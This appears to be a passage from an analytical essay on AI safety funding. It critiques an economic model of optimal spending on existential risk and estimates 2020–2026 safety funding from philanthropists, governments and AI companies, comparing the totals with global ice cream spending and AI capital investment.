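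The larger percentages are hard to reconcile with the prices Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The equations include ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost to people. If all ten years are included in the cost, the best budget under the baseline assumptions is zero, and more of the simulations would also give zero.

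That doesn't defeat the case for spending, because the assumed baseline risk may be too low. In a survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the first dollars would be worth spending even if the full cost is counted.

In slides from August 2025, Jones called his simple calculation incomplete because it left out how effective mitigation is. He concluded that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, was straightforward to justify. That is about $300 per American, which is worth paying if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 3 in 100,000. On his baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by only about 1 in 100,000. If the money did as much good per dollar as Shulman and Thornley's package, it would lower the risk by about 14 in 100,000. Whether the spending is justified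 depends on which estimate is closer to the truth, and neither paper has measurements that could settle that. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones said he couldn't name the right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". A modest budget for measures that clearly work would easily pass his test, but that is weaker support for spending than his percentages suggest.

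### What a flood of money could do

In Jones's model, extra spending may fail to reduce the risk but can never increase it. In practice, spending might increase the risk. People trying to reduce the risk from AI often accuse one another of increasing it, for example by helping to make AI more capable.

In his speech, Leigh treats the risk as depending on two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity, with prevention restraining the first or building up the second. A grant that adds to both could leave people in more danger than before. Leigh argues that when the danger is extinction, uncertainty is a reason to put more weight on prevention, since nobody gets to learn from the mistake. That is a good argument when the uncertainty is about the size of the risk, but uncertainty about whether a programme helps or harms is a reason to try it on a small scale first.

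How quickly the money could be spent well is a separate problem. *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?* (Hughes-Smith, 2026) reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to charitable giving. The estimate covers all causes, but its range includes the $60 billion the world spent on ice cream. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the absorption problem* argues that most charities can't credibly claim they could use much more money both well and quickly.

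Money can also damage the organisations that receive it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) looks at what might happen if staff at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, give large sums to AI safety groups. Some of those groups assess AI companies, so they could come to depend on people with a stake in a company they are meant to judge. METR, which evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives for this reason. Donors and recipients also tend to share a worldview, so a surge of donations could spread their shared blind spots through the field.

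These objections apply more strongly to some kinds of spending than others. Manufacturers already know how to make protective equipment and vaccines, and could expand production if governments placed orders. AI safety research needs experienced supervisors, who take years to train. The money in Shulman and Thornley's package would therefore be much easier to spend well than $100 billion a year on AI safety research.

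Jones's model leaves out this constraint. Its optimal yearly budget is 16.9% of GDP if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is twenty years away, even though a field with only five years has less time to train people. In 2021, Ord suggested that the world match what it spends on ice cream and "take it from there". This is vague, but it lets funders see what the first few billion dollars achieve before they commit to a fixed share of world GDP.

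## How AI safety funding has changed since 2020

Ord compared the tens of millions of dollars spent on AI safety each year with the billions spent on making AI more capable. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, gives the safety figure as $10 million to $50 million for 2020. The overview also cites two earlier estimates. The Centre for Effective Altruism put the field's total spending at about $9 million in 2017, and 80,000 Hours put spending by effective altruists at about $40 million in 2019.

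In September 2026 a single grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, expected to commit more than $1 billion that year. That is at least 20 times what the whole AI safety field spent in 2020, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

### Counting the money

Announcements about AI safety funding can mislead because they often give the total for several years. According to Zaremba in *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, was planning in June 2026 to invest $25 billion in "AI resilience" and curing diseases. He gave no timetable beyond "the years ahead" and didn't say how the money would be divided between the two causes. Gifts received can mislead in the same way. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021, but its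 grants for 2025 totaled $7.08 million. Counting the gift as spending would make 2021 look like a bigger year than 2025 for the whole field.

Some funders also give money to other funders. Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and also makes small grants. Adding up both organisations' grants therefore counts some of the money twice.

Spending on security and general AI research is the hardest to classify. UKRI, the British government's main research funder, committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, for subjects including edge computing and sustainable AI. Some of that may help safety, but the total shouldn't count as safety funding. OpenAI's $1 billion for cyberdefence is harder to classify. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), it will provide AI tools, training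 and technical help to organisations that run critical American services. AI-assisted attacks on those services could do severe harm. But the totals below exclude this commitment because most of it is for ordinary security work and some of the help consists of OpenAI's own technology.

### Philanthropy

Growth was slow and uneven at first. McAleese found that grants from the main AI safety funds rose by an average of about $13 million a year. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, then closed in November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. According to a comment on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, funding for longtermist and existential risk work as a whole fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024.

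Coefficient Giving then expanded very quickly. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of Coefficient Giving's work in these fields writes that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). The forecast of more than $1 billion for 2026 covers the same work and includes $352 million from August alone.

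Narrower definitions give much smaller numbers. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* has an estimate of $63.6 million for the same funder in 2024, in a comment on the forum LessWrong. Technical AI safety research alone received $46 million that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). At least part of the difference between the $168 million and Ord's 2020 range is therefore probably due to a broader definition rather than growth. Funding has still grown since 2024, with technical research alone more than tripling to $157 million in 2025.

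AI giving grew faster than the organisation had expected. In the March 2026 letter, the chief executive warned that it might not "increase dramatically" that year, but by September the organisation was on course to triple it. Its staff thought that transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and they wanted the field to be ready for a possible wave of new donors. They were also short of people to find and assess grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues at length that this shortage is a constraint, so some of the limit on how much money the field can absorb lies with the funders.

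Much of the $1 billion will be spent after 2026. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three years. If the average commitment is spent evenly over two years, spending in 2026 would be half of the $1 billion committed that year plus half of the $351 million committed the year before, or about $675 million. The same method gives about $260 million for 2025.

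The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was for years the second largest funder. Longterm Wiki lists $5.7 million for the fund in 2020. The fund expected to distribute $34.92 million in 2025, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million of this went to AI. The fund's main round for 2026 came to about $64 million. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the recommended grants, which may already be counted in Coefficient Giving's total because he is also its main source of money.

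The best recent tally of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a platform where donors fund projects directly. The bulletin, last updated on 1 November, lists amounts for 13 funders that total about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, accounts for $10 million in 2025 and an estimated $20 million in 2026.

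The 2026 total is probably too high. Manifund warns that some money is counted in more than one row. It lists Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, at $200 million, based on a target that Longview has since removed from its website. The $100 million listed for Macroscopic is the most that Macroscopic plans to give, and it includes money for animal welfare.

Manifund's figure of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is the least certain item. In June the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it hadn't published a list of them. The programme covers defences against engineered pathogens, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of AI models, so model safety might have received most of the money or very little. The Foundation also expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year across all its programmes,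 and much of that clearly isn't for safety. For example, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announces $50 million for local nonprofits.

A cautious count for 2026 would therefore include only Coefficient Giving's $675 million and Tallinn's $34 million, for a total of about $710 million. For 2025, Coefficient Giving's $260 million and the known grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute total about $300 million. The high figures are Manifund's totals, plus the Future of Life Institute's $7 million for 2025.

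Much larger sums may follow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, refers to $40 billion a year that depends on two companies' stock market listings. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. None of this is AI safety funding yet. Shareholders have to sell their shares and decide when to give, and they may prefer other causes. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from the roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets behind Ransohoff's estimate and models how much would be left for AI safety after each of these steps.

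### Governments

Britain has the largest public programme with a clear budget. In April 2023 its government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which grew into the AI Security Institute. The institute now has £66 million per financial year, about $88 million, and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before release and advises their developers on safety. This work is aimed at severe harm from advanced AI, so the whole budget can reasonably count as AI safety funding. The institute also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, but their value shouldn't count because other researchers use them too.

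The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems act as intended. The fund had reached more than £27 million by February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That total includes £5.6 million from OpenAI and gifts from other companies and philanthropists, so adding their contributions to it would count them twice. The total is also not a yearly budget, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

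Other public sums are smaller or harder to separate from other spending. ARIA, a British agency for speculative research, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a multi-year programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. Canada's 2024 budget provided C$50 million over five years for a national AI safety institute. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre now also works with two federal research agencies on AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's research on understanding and controlling AI. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act but also promotes the use of AI in Europe, so its whole budget would be a poor measure of safety spending.

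Government AI safety programmes come to about $90 million a year if only the AI Security Institute is counted. Adding the whole Alignment Project, a year's share of the ARIA and Canadian money, and $10 million for the American centre brings the total to about $160 million. This is a large change from 2020, when governments had hardly any such programmes, but philanthropists still spend several times as much.

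### AI companies

The leading AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety. Zaremba writes that they are investing "substantial resources" in it, but doesn't give a figure.

McAleese estimated the companies' spending on safety from staff numbers. He guessed how many people worked on safety at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, and multiplied by typical salaries. He then roughly doubled the result to cover other costs, based on the tax returns of two nonprofit research groups. He put the four teams at between 25 and 95 people, and his central estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought this was probably too low, because companies are likely to spend far more on computing than nonprofits do.

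That estimate is now badly out of date. The companies are much larger, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote in March 2026 that people working on safety at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. If the companies employed 95 safety staff, the top of McAleese's range, at $1 million each, they would spend about $100 million. If they employed 1,000 at the same pay, they would spend $1 billion. Nobody outside the companies has the actual numbers, so these figures are illustrations, but they show how much of the field's total is a guess.

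Even with full company accounts, it would be hard to decide which work counts as safety. McAleese credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and he treats this as a contribution to safety. The technique also made chatbots much more useful to paying customers, so a company could book the same team's salaries under safety or product development.

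Companies disclose more about the money they give to others. In late 2023, AI developers and philanthropists set up an AI Safety Fund with over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants of its own. Manifund reports that the AI Safety Fund made no new grants in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding down. The largest recent gift is computing worth $250 million over five years, which the chipmaker NVIDIA committed in October 2026 to research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year at NVIDIA's own valuation, and an unknown part of it is for security.

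### Totals against ice cream and AI investment

The table gives low and high totals in millions of dollars a year. The 2020 figures are Ord's range for the whole field, and the company figures use illustrative staff counts of 95 and 1,000. The last row divides IMARC's figure of $60 billion for ice cream in 2018 by each total.

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | – | 300–570 | 710–1,850 |
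| Governments | – | 90–160 | 90–160 |
| AI companies | – | 100–1,000 | 100–1,000 |
| **Total** | **10–50** | **490–1,730** | **900–3,010** |
| Ice cream spending as a multiple of the total | 1,200–6,000 | 35–122 | 20–67 |

AI safety spending is still below ice cream spending on any reasonable count. The lowest recent estimate for the ice cream market, $32 billion, is more than ten times the high estimate of AI safety spending for 2026. If the OpenAI Foundation spent its entire $25 billion on AI safety that year, the total would still be only about $28 billion. Companies would need about 30,000 safety staff at $1 million each to close the gap themselves. The high estimate is also only about 3% of the $100 billion a year that Jones thought was straightforward to justify.

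The gap has nevertheless narrowed greatly. On the low count, AI safety alone now receives about $860 million, which was Ord's upper limit for spending on all existential risks in 2018. Manifund also runs Trace, a database that by November 2026 had recorded $3.5 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2007. That total equals about three weeks of the world's spending on ice cream, though many of the entries are estimates and software assigned most of the labels describing what grants were for.

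Whether AI safety funding has grown faster than AI investment depends on what counts as AI investment in 2020. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together reported a little under $100 billion of capital spending that year and about $400 billion in 2025. Safety funding rose from at most 0.05% of their capital spending to between 0.12% and 0.43%. However, AI accounted for little of that spending in 2020 and much of it in 2025.

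Ord gave spending on AI capabilities only as "billions". If that meant $5 billion, safety funding in 2020 was between 0.2% and 1% of it. Safety funding has since grown roughly 35 to 50 times, so it has grown as fast as AI spending only if the latter was below about $175 billion to $250 billion in 2025. The four companies' data centres alone may well have cost more than that, and other companies and investors also spent heavily. The ratio of safety funding to capabilities spending has therefore probably fallen, although data centres also run AI for customers, and Ord's "billions" may not have included buildings. The rapid growth in grants during 2026 may not reverse this, since early that year the same four companies planned to raise their capital spending to more than $600 billion.
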